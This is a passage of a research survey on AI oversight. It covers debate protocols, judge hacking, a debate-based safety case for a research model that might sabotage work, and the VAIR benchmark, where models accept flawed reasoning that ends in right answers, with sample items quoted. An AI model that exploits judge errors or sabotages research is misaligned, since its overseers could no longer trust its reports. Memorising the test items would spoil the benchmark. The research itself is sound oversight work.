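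This protects the judge from false arguments, but true ones can lose too. The honest prover can count on winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the answer. The 100-step chain is very unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises that of the conclusion from 37% to 90%. An honest prover would need a more stable argument for the same conclusion, perhaps one with several separate lines of support, and such an argument isn't guaranteed to exist. The judge still has to be right about the small claims at the end.

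In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the number of places in the transcript that the judge has to look at. They prove that the problems a debate can settle with a number of look-ups proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. (The "/poly" means that the computer may also use a short hint that depends only on the size of the input.) So efficient debate can settle any problem within its reach with very few look-ups, and the number only doubles when the input grows from a thousand symbols to a million.

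The theorem limits how many look-ups the judge needs, but not how much effort each one takes. In the theorem, a look-up returns a symbol that the judge reads perfectly and combines with others by a fixed calculation. In a debate between language models, it might return a sentence about consciousness, which could take the judge an afternoon to understand and still leave them unsure.

Every guarantee so far assumes that the judge makes no errors, makes only random ones, or is correct by definition, but real errors have patterns. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 result by Voudouris and others that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win. Exploiting such errors is called *judge hacking*. For example, repeating a debate twenty-five times doesn't help if the judge takes 57 for a prime,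 because the verdict is wrong every time, and training teaches the debaters to steer their arguments towards 57.

Voudouris and others suggest diverse juries as a remedy. If one juror mistakes 57 for a prime and the others don't, a majority vote gives the right answer. This assumes that the jurors make different mistakes, which is least likely when a whole field shares a mistaken intuition or when the jurors are language models trained on much the same text.

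### A safety case with four premises

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Buhl and others sketched one, based on debate, for a model that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the model to be honest, and keeps training it while it works. The argument rests on four claims: the model has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means being mostly honest, the model won't become much less honest in use, and its job can tolerate some errors.

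None of the four claims is proved, and the sketch was offered partly as a list of research problems. The first claim fails if training never leads the model to try the winning strategies, or if the model deliberately avoids them. The second claim, which the theorems address, needs honest play to win when the debaters have limited computing power. The protocols of 2023 and 2025 show this only for reasoning that people could check step by step or for stable arguments. The second claim also needs a judge without errors that a debater can learn to exploit, which no theorem guarantees. The third claim depends on continued training catching any drift before it does harm.

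The fourth claim makes the other three less demanding, since the model only has to be mostly honest. A thousand small experiments may still add up to useful research even if a few of the reports are false. But the fourth claim also limits what the safety case can cover. If the model's task is to write the one argument a company will rely on to decide whether to deploy a much more powerful successor, a single error may be unacceptable.

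The people who assess the case also have to rely on indirect evidence because, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to test proxies instead, such as the model's honesty in an evaluation, and then decide how far the results apply to the situations that matter. Bowkis and colleagues consider that decision itself a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

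## Tests in which the same model both solves and grades

Theory doesn't settle whether language models judge reasoning better than they produce it. Researchers can try to find out by asking a model to solve some problems and grade solutions to the same problems, then comparing the results. But a model that can solve a problem can often grade a solution without following its reasoning. It works out the answer itself and gives full marks if the solution's last line matches. This shortcut does well on most collections of solutions, because a solution with a wrong answer always contains an error and one with a right answer usually doesn't. A good grading score may therefore reflect little more than the model's ability to solve the problems.

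*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test on which the shortcut fails. Models that solved nearly all of the problems did much worse at grading them.

### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

The test set is called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning, or VAIR. It contains 1,001 mathematics problems, each with a solution that ends in the expected answer but has a flaw planted in its reasoning. Most of the problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder collection. In one of them, Jeff collects matchbox cars. He has twice as many cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total, and the question is how many trucks he has. A sound solution might point out that trucks make up a third of the collection, so there are 60 ÷ 3 = 20. Sun and colleagues spoiled solutions in four ways, which for this problem would work as follows:

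- Missing premises (258 items): the question no longer mentions the 60 vehicles, but the solution still uses the number.
- Shuffled reasoning (259 items): all the steps are there, but some of them rely on results that only appear later.
- Missing reasoning (228 items): the solution mentions the 60 vehicles and jumps to 20 without the step in between.
- Circular reasoning (256 items): the solution asserts that the answer must be 20, with impressive vocabulary and no calculation.

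Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular solutions, and the researchers checked every item by hand.

In the evaluation task, the grader sees a problem and a solution and gives the solution a mark from 0 to 3, where 3 means it has no flaws. The instructions include a rubric and six marked examples. Sun and colleagues counted a mark as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got anything less, so taking a single point off a flawed solution was enough.

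They also built two control sets from 861 of the original problems. One pairs the problems with sound solutions and right answers, and the other pairs them with flawed solutions and wrong answers. The sound solutions are needed because a grader that rejected everything would score 100% on VAIR. The flawed solutions test whether models can reject bad work when a wrong answer signals the flaw.

| | Solving | Grading sound solutions, right answers | Grading flawed solutions, wrong answers | Grading flawed solutions, right answers (VAIR) |
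|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 94.7% or more | 90.5–96.6% | 97.4–99.9% | 25.2–83.4% |
| 195 people | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the lowest VAIR score. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 83.4%, which means it still gave full marks to one flawed solution in six.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so models might have recognised its style instead of the mistakes. To test this, Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write 240 new solutions with wrong answers in the style of the original sound solutions. Five models graded these and still rejected between 89% and 99.6% of them.

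The people were American adults with at least a secondary education, recruited online. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same rubric and examples as the models. They were 6.3 points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems, so in this study the generation–evaluation gap has the same direction for people and models and differs mainly in size. People spent less time grading than solving. But the models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems, so lack of effort doesn't explain their grading mistakes.

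There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. People also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, far more than the models did, and they had easier problems, all from GSM8K. On the scale that Yin and colleagues use for judges, where a constant verdict scores 0 and a perfect judge 100, people score 58, GPT-5 between 42 and 48, and Fable 5 between 74 and 80. The best models were therefore already better graders than these people, but they are unusual in how far their grading lags behind their solving.

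Second, the solving score counts only the final answer. A model that skipped a step but reached the right answer got full credit as a solver, though as a grader it was supposed to penalise skipped steps. If Sun and colleagues had marked the models' own solutions by the rubric, the solving scores might have been lower and the gap smaller.

### Jeff's matchbox cars

The dataset's circular solution to Jeff's problem uses jargon like "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and "Law of Categorical Consistency" but never calculates anything. Its main claim is that 20 is the only whole number that, when doubled to give the number of cars, completes the set of 60.

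GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It rewrote the main claim as t + 2t = 60, derived 3t = 60 and t = 20, and confirmed that 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles. It judged the invented principles unnecessary but harmless.

Sun and colleagues classify this as inventing a justification, because the student never wrote the equation that GPT-6 Astra credited them with. The derivation did come from the grader, but the grader's reading isn't absurd. The student does say, in inflated language, that 20 and its double make 60, which anyone can check. In complexity theory, 20 would be called a certificate. However, nothing suggests that the student could have found it. A teacher should take off points for that, but it needn't matter to someone who only wants to know how many trucks Jeff has.

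In two other examples, models identified a flaw but did not penalize it. Henry goes on a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution states that 40 miles remained after the first stop, "so" Henry travelled 25 miles between stops. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing 15 miles, inferred that the student had subtracted them mentally, and gave a 3. In the other example, a solution adds up the hours Jake spent watching a show before working out the hours for each day. GPT-5.4 recalculated every figure, found that they all matched, called the order "not ideal" and gave a 3. One of the six examples in its instructions was a solution with its steps out of order, which received a 1.

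### Why the models accept flawed solutions

Sun and colleagues blame what they call *answer confirmation bias*. When a model can reach the right answer by itself and finds that answer in a solution, it judges the solution's steps more favourably. They looked for this bias in what the models wrote while grading and in the models' internal workings.

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they give a verdict. Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the graders' chains of thought by whether the grader solved the problem first or went through the solution step by step, and by whether it missed, excused or penalised the flaw. On VAIR, graders often solved the problem first and then missed or excused the flaw. They rarely excused flaws when the solution's answer was wrong.

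This classification is fairly rough. The researchers labelled 100 of the texts themselves and agreed with Haiku 73% of the time on how the grader proceeded and 75% of the time on how it treated the flaw. Chance agreement on how the grader proceeded would have been about 51%, given that there were two options and how often each side used them. On the treatment of the flaw, Haiku could have reached 65% by answering "penalised" every time. Its errors also leaned towards the hypothesis, since it put 47 of the 100 texts in the solve-first group and the researchers put 38 there. For several of the commercial models, Haiku saw only a summary of the chain of thought. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes before its verdict may not have produced that verdict.

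Sun and colleagues therefore studied the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) of four models with public weights, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. They recorded the activations just after the model finished reading a solution and before it started grading. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to use these activations to tell sound solutions that the model accepted from flawed solutions that it rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was 89% accurate on new cases of the same two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

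A less interesting explanation is that the probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the truth, because the model accepted every sound solution and rejected every flawed one in the probe's training data. Such a probe would fail on flawed solutions that the model accepts, whatever the model's activations represent. The same doubt applies to the finding that, as the model writes its chain of thought about a flawed solution it will end up accepting, the probes' estimate of the probability that the solution is valid rises from about 0.5 to above 0.8. The model could be detecting the flaw and then discounting it because the answer is right, or the probes could just be tracking the model as it moves toward its verdict.

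A further probe avoids this problem, because Sun and colleagues trained it on all the groups, with the true labels. For GPT-oss-20B, its accuracy on wrongly accepted solutions was close to chance overall, but the average hides large differences between types of flaw:

| Planted flaw | GPT-oss-20B rejects | Its probe flags | Qwen3-235B rejects | Its probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
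| Missing premises | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, although the probe flagged 84%. Even if the probe flagged every solution the model rejected, it must also have flagged about 79% of those the model accepted. So the model's activations carry information about the disorder in many solutions that still get full marks. This fits a bias, but it fits equally well with a model that detects the disorder and, like GPT-5.4, doesn't treat it as an error. With missing premises, the probe does hardly better than the model, which suggests that the model doesn't detect that they are missing.

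The most direct test of cause and effect was *patching*. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and raised the answer by one, for example from 20 trucks to 21. They ran the model on the changed text and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original text, replacing its activations at the answer with the saved ones. The reasoning in the solution stayed the same. Depending on the model, this flipped 52% to 86% of the verdicts to "incorrect", about as many as changing the answer in the text did. Replacing the activations in a single layer flipped 14% to 47%. The rates didn't differ significantly between the four types of flaw.

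So the verdict depends heavily on the answer. It's less clear that a right answer keeps the model from detecting the flaw, because a wrong answer is a new and valid reason to reject a solution. In one published example, the solution simplifies an algebraic expression using invented axioms. After patching, GPT-oss-20B rejected it because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the quoted part of its reasoning doesn't mention the axioms. Sun and colleagues count this as a strict rejection, but an unbiased grader that had overlooked the axioms and then checked the answer would also have changed its verdict. A better measure would be how often the patched models name the planted flaw.

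The evidence therefore suggests that these models grade largely by the answer and give the steps less weight than their instructions demand. It doesn't settle whether a right answer also distorts how they grade the steps. Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards only right answers, but they didn't test this, and reward models trained to judge individual steps also did poorly on VAIR.

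### Whether a missing step is a flaw

All of these scores depend on the planted flaws being real flaws, which is debatable for the missing steps. Mathematicians often leave out steps, and any reader of the solution about Henry's trip can supply the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25. The people in the study were close to chance on missing steps. Either they often overlooked the gap or they saw it and didn't mind, and the study doesn't show which. If ordinary readers split about evenly on whether a solution deserves full marks, giving it full marks is weak evidence of bad judgement.

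The instructions include graded examples of shuffled steps and an invented premise, but not of a missing step. The rubric covers missing steps only by listing "logical leaps" as a reason for a mark of 1. Giving a 3 to a shuffled solution therefore contradicts a clear example, whatever one thinks of the standard, but the guidance on missing steps is easier to overlook. Sun and colleagues' finding is supported by the results from a shorter prompt, which told the four open models to mark any solution with logical gaps as incorrect. They still graded much worse than they solved.

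Reasonable people might dispute the labels on the shuffled and shortened solutions, which make up 487 of the 1,001 items. A grader that caught every invented premise and every circular argument, but saw nothing wrong with the shuffled and shortened solutions, would score 51.3%. GPT-5's score of 51.6% doesn't mean it graded this way, but a grader could score about that low because of these two labels alone.

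The labels can't explain everything, though, because o1's score of 25.2% is far too low for that. A missing premise is also a flaw by almost any standard, yet GPT-oss-20B accepted 32% of the solutions that relied on a fact not given in the question, and Qwen3-235B accepted 27%.

Models can also be too strict about missing steps. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The model often identified real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also took off marks for omissions that the course's conventions allowed. On one part of a longer problem, the two groups of assistants agreed on 93% of the grades for solution quality, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants on only 33%. Conventions determine how much a proof may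 leave out, so a grader that doesn't know them can be too strict or too lenient.

*Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* (2023) explains that a circular argument is deductively valid, because every statement follows from itself. But it gives no independent reason to believe the conclusion, and its validity makes it hard to recognise as a fallacy. Yet most models easily rejected the circular solutions in VAIR. The style may have helped them, since Gemini was instructed to write as pompously as possible. A circular argument would probably be harder to catch if it were written in plain prose, with many pages between the assumption and the conclusion.

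### Other comparisons of solving and grading

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports a generation–evaluation gap in the same direction on a wider range of tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models were often less accurate at judging whether a given solution was correct than at solving the task. Judging accuracy depends on the share of solutions that are correct, so the kinds of errors the models made are more informative. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions. Both patterns involve accepting incorrect solutions, which is also the typical failure on VAIR.

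The checking programs that models wrote for Yin and colleagues tended to make the opposite error, rejecting valid solutions. They accepted 79% of valid solutions on average when an AI agent's task was to call software tools, but only 40% when it was to write code.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also finds that explicit criteria make models more accurate judges. Sun and colleagues supplied such criteria and the models still failed, so a rubric is evidently not enough, and it can even make grading worse. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) had models grade competition proofs from 0 to 7, with and without an official mark scheme. With the scheme, larger models distributed the points better, but smaller models gave inflated marks to wrong proofs that resembled the right one. The smaller models did better without it, apparently because they then had to look at the proof more closely.

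The idea that models might produce better than they judge predates reasoning models. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models trained to imitate expert work can learn to produce it without understanding it equally well. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and common sense. For each task, a model wrote a response and separately picked the correct response from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models wrote better responses than people did but was worse at picking the correct one. The difference grew when the candidates were harder to tell apart. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% when the wrong candidates were on unrelated topics and 19% when they were subtly wrong.

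West and colleagues also questioned models about their own texts. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then claimed that the story mentions only one design. This tests reading comprehension more than the ability to judge arguments. They also define the paradox by comparison with people, claiming that a person who writes as well as GPT-4 would understand more than it does. A model could fit that description and still be better at picking good answers than at writing them.

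*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) directly compared solving and grading by having models answer 905 trivia questions and then judge other models' answers.

| Model | Answering | Judging others' answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged less accurately than they answered, while Google's PaLM-2 judged more accurately than it answered. Most of the shortfall came from judging answers by Vicuna-13b, a weak model. GPT-3.5 judged only 33% of these answers correctly, though accepting them all would have been right 46% of the time. Vicuna's answers were also messy, and it sometimes added new questions after them. The poor judging of a weak model's answers seems to conflict with *Variation in Verification*, which found that judges catch fewer errors as generators improve. But weak models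 may make more obvious mistakes and also write answers in a form that a judge doesn't expect.

Oh and colleagues also analyzed just the questions that the judge had answered correctly. On these, the judges got between 80% and 90% of their verdicts right, although in some sense they already had the answer. VAIR shows models relying too much on an answer they know, whereas these older models failed to use a known answer consistently.

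In all of these comparisons the judge mostly graded work by other people or other models, but a model that grades its own work has another disadvantage. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models. One likely reason is that whatever led a model to a mistake also makes the mistake look right to it afterwards. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes how a model that writes competition proofs and a second copy that grades them can end up with a deeply flawed proof that the grader accepts almost completely. The paper accepts the intuition that grading a proof is easier than finding one, but argues that this supports only verdicts of right or wrong.

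### How people judge each other's arguments

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper alludes to *The Enigma of Reason*, a 2017 book by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. The enigma is that people reason so badly in psychologists' experiments even though reasoning is supposed to be a human strength. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) had argued that reasoning evolved for argument, not for solitary thought. Speakers need reasons to convince others, and listeners need to tell good reasons from bad ones to avoid being misled. Their theory predicts that people will produce one-sided arguments but evaluate other people's arguments fairly well.

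Their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, but 80% did in an experiment where groups discussed the task. In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only after someone thoroughly convinced them. Many people can evidently recognise a correct argument that they couldn't have produced, at least when the correct answer can be demonstrated.

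In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this more directly by having people unknowingly judge their own arguments. Participants chose answers to five short logic problems and wrote an argument for each. They then saw the problems again, this time with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. For one problem, the experimenters showed people their own answer and argument as somebody else's, and told them that they had originally given a different answer.

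About half of the participants noticed. Among those who didn't, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in a second. In the second experiment, they rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers. Writing the arguments hadn't helped them tell wrong answers from right ones. When participants first had to justify a quick intuitive answer, 17% of those with a wrong answer changed it, as did 13% of those with a right one, and the difference wasn't significant.

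People therefore judged these arguments better when they thought someone else had written them, but still not well. They accepted 57% of the arguments for right answers and 31% of those for wrong ones, a score of 26 on the scale where a perfect judge gets 100. The results also exclude everyone who noticed the trick, and people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice it.

The most important limit is that the trick made people disagree with the argument they were judging. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research on *belief bias*, which found that people who agree with a conclusion accept most arguments for it and hardly distinguish good ones from bad ones. A grader who knows the right answer to a VAIR problem is in this position. People may have done relatively well on VAIR partly because they often didn't know the answer. They got one problem in five wrong when solving them,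 and they spent less time grading than solving, so many of them probably had no answer of their own to compare with. Sun and colleagues tested only members of the public, and mathematicians grading the same solutions might behave more like the models.

Belief bias also appears outside logic puzzles. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024), people rated fallacious arguments about cannabis, genetically modified organisms, euthanasia, immigration and nuclear power. In nine of ten sets of fallacies, their attitude to the topic predicted their ratings better than their cognitive abilities and thinking style. A model trained on human ratings of arguments could therefore learn the raters' opinions along with their standards.

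### When there is no answer to match

VAIR measures how a grader treats bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. Every item is of that kind, so VAIR doesn't measure how common such solutions are in practice. The harm in accepting one depends on whether people need the reasoning as well as the answer.

The planted flaws are also simpler than many real ones. They come from deleting or rearranging sentences, or from asking a model to write confident nonsense, while honest mistakes in long arguments are usually more plausible. Passing VAIR would therefore be a minimum requirement for a judge of reasoning, so failing it is more informative than passing.

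The design can't be applied directly to conceptual questions, because it requires introducing errors into the reasoning while keeping a known right answer. A model can't calculate the right answer to a question about personal identity and check an argument against it, so it might have to read the argument more carefully. But it may favour one view of personal identity, and could judge arguments by whether they agree with that view. To test this, researchers could adapt the study of fallacies by writing equally bad arguments for both sides of a question, finding out which side the model favours, and checking whether it rates the arguments for that side higher.

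## How the two abilities grow with scale and training

VAIR and similar tests compare a model's solving and grading at one point in its development. To find out whether judging improves faster than solving, researchers have to follow both across model sizes and stages of training. They also need a measure other than the difference between the two accuracies, because that difference doesn't stay meaningful as the model improves.

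### The self-filtering gain

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's answers improve when a judge filters them. If f is the generator, g the judge, J(f) the average quality of the generator's answers and J(f[g]) the average quality after filtering by g's verdicts, then

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

When the same model generates and judges the answers, this is the self-filtering gain, which the paper calls the generation–verification gap. For mathematics problems, an answer's quality is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

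In the paper's example problem, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, so she earns $10. A generator model writes five answers, of which three are right. The judge accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, which raises the share of right answers from 60% to two thirds, a gain of 6.7 points. The judge's verdicts are correct on three of the five answers, so its accuracy is 60%, the same as the generator's, and comparing accuracies would show no advantage.

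A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gain, dividing the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%.

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had only been pretrained, sampling 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH. The smallest models mostly gained nothing, whichever judging method they used. Among larger models that reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gain rose steadily with pretraining computation. The researchers conjecture that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to this gain.

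The absolute gain didn't follow this pattern. The results for Qwen-2 on GSM8K suggest why (sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and gains are in percentage points):

| Generator | Judge: 0.5B | Judge: 1.5B | Judge: 7B | Judge: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5B | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
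| 72B | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

A larger judge helps a given generator more, but a larger generator benefits less from a given judge. When a model filters its own outputs, the judge and generator grow together and these effects largely cancel, so the gain stays between 2 and 3 points from 1.5B to 72B parameters.

The relative gain also rises partly because of how it is calculated. The judge in the first worked example accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. With this same judge, the relative gain is 20% when the generator is right 20% of the time, 43% when it is right 60% of the time and 54% when it is right 95% of the time. The trend therefore shows that larger models can remove a larger share of their own errors, but not that their judgement improves faster than their solving. The rows of the table are better evidence that judgement improves with size, because the generator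 stays the same within each row.

### Where the gain disappears

On trivia questions, Qwen-2's accuracy rose from 7% to 41% as the model got larger, but its gain from self-filtering stayed below one point. Song and colleagues expected the gain to be small, because a model can't check an answer against a fact it hasn't learned.

The sudoku results were more surprising. Checking a completed grid is easy in theory, and the puzzles were only 4 by 4, yet most models gained nothing. Only the largest models improved, and they improved a lot. Qwen-2 72B went from 9% to about 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku, which would explain why most models couldn't do the check.

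When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The trained models were right more often on a single attempt, but less likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts. The judge may have been discarding rare but correct answers.

Lu and colleagues found almost no self-filtering gain in Qwen3 and DeepSeek models trained to reason at length, and suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These counts don't show that the checks worked, but there is also evidence that learning to verify solutions helps a model write them. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026),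 a model trained first to verify competitive programming solutions and then to write them reached an accuracy of about 0.38, compared with 0.33 without the first stage. A small self-filtering gain can therefore mean that a model's ability to judge answers has already improved the ones it writes.

Methods that turn a model's judgements into a training signal still seem to work better at larger sizes. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports improvements on mathematics that grow with model size, with mixed results for the smallest models. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports the same trend on tasks without an answer key, where models learned from their own comparisons of pairs of answers. The trained model beat its untrained version in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6B parameters and 75.2% at 14B.

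### Recognising a fact before recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) doubted the claim that there is no gap between models' ability to answer trivia questions and their ability to judge answers. This is hard to study with real facts because nobody knows how often each one appeared in a model's training data. So they invented 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science and society, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten different sentences and fine-tuned eight models on them, using a smaller version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to say whether a wrong candidate was.

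The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and for a period they verified well above chance while producing almost none of the answers. More training usually closed the gap, though the smaller Phi-4 never closed it. The models answered questions such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria about as accurately as before, so they hadn't simply learned to say yes to any question about it.

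Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about a thousand sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined gradually and levelled off well above it, especially in the larger models. This durability was a drawback when the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one, because the models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real updates rarely include one either.

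They also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The false statements contained slightly altered numbers. The last column of the table, which isn't from the paper, gives the score of an imaginary model that verifies only by recalling the answer and tosses a coin when it can't.

| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts true statements | Rejects false ones | Verification accuracy | Recall plus coin tosses |
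|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

Davidson and colleagues report gaps of 18 to 39 points between producing and verifying. But guessing accounts for nearly all of the gap for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which scores below chance, so these averages are not evidence that the models recognise more facts than they can recall.

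Narrower results are more convincing. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its accuracy at judging scores was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% it would get by recalling half the scores and guessing on the rest. This fits the results for invented facts, where a gap between recognising and producing facts appeared only when a model had seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to produce it.

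Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough to close it. This is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy of 41% or less, unless they knew some of the facts well and the rest not at all. The source of the wrong answers probably matters too. The experimenters supply them in *The Future of Facts*, but the model itself generates them in *Mind the Gap*, so they are answers it was already likely to give.

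### Problem, generator and judge

*Variation in Verification* tries to separate the effects of the problem, the generator and the judge. Its experiments used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and judge, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts.

On easier problems, judges accepted more of the right answers but didn't consistently reject more of the wrong ones. The paper's case studies suggest that judges often compare a solution with their own answer, which is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem.

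Judges catch a smaller share of errors when the generator is stronger. In the example mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors in mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder problems can't explain the drop, because the comparison includes only problems on which every generator made mistakes. In the published examples, weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

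Models that solve more problems are usually better judges, but how much better depends on how hard the problems are. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved almost in proportion to solving. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which judges accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard problems about texts, judges did worse than guessing.

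Filtering therefore helps most when the generator is fairly weak. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the three times larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, and filtering by GPT-4o cut that gap to 2.5. With the stronger Qwen2.5-72B as generator, the gain from filtering never rose much above 10 points, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than the small Qwen2.5-7B. All these models are well behind today's best, but the generator's strength had the same effect in the paper's tests with reasoning models. This effect is a problem for supervising a model that is stronger than its judge.

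### Judgements in a model's internal states

A judge's written verdict may not use everything the model has computed about an answer. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unused information in four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B wrote solutions to mathematics and science problems, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 1 to 5 for logic, factual accuracy, fluency, completeness and faithfulness to the problem. The small models then read the same solutions. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict DeepSeek's scores from the small models' activations, typically with fewer than 100 examples per score.

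The classifiers scored 80–90% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, when they only had to separate good solutions from bad ones. On most tasks this was more than 20 points higher than the same models' written verdicts. Predicting the exact score was harder, at 50–60%. Li and colleagues also used the classifiers to choose training solutions for Llama-2-7B, which then did about as well as when DeepSeek chose them and better than when they were chosen at random.

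Li and colleagues' evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that evaluation takes much less capacity than generation, because their classifiers learned to predict DeepSeek's scores rather than whether a solution was right. The classifiers may have relied on features that raise DeepSeek's scores without making a solution more likely to be right. Training them also required scores from a stronger model, and none exists when the model being supervised is the strongest. Sun and colleagues' classifiers, which learned from true labels, detected shuffled steps that the model had missed, but hardly any additional missing premises. So a model's internal states sometimes contain a better judgement than its verdict, but we can't assume that they always do.

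### When judge and generator make the same mistakes

Lu and colleagues found that filtering helped most when the judge came from a different model family than the generator. A likely reason is that related models make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a formula that corrects for chance:

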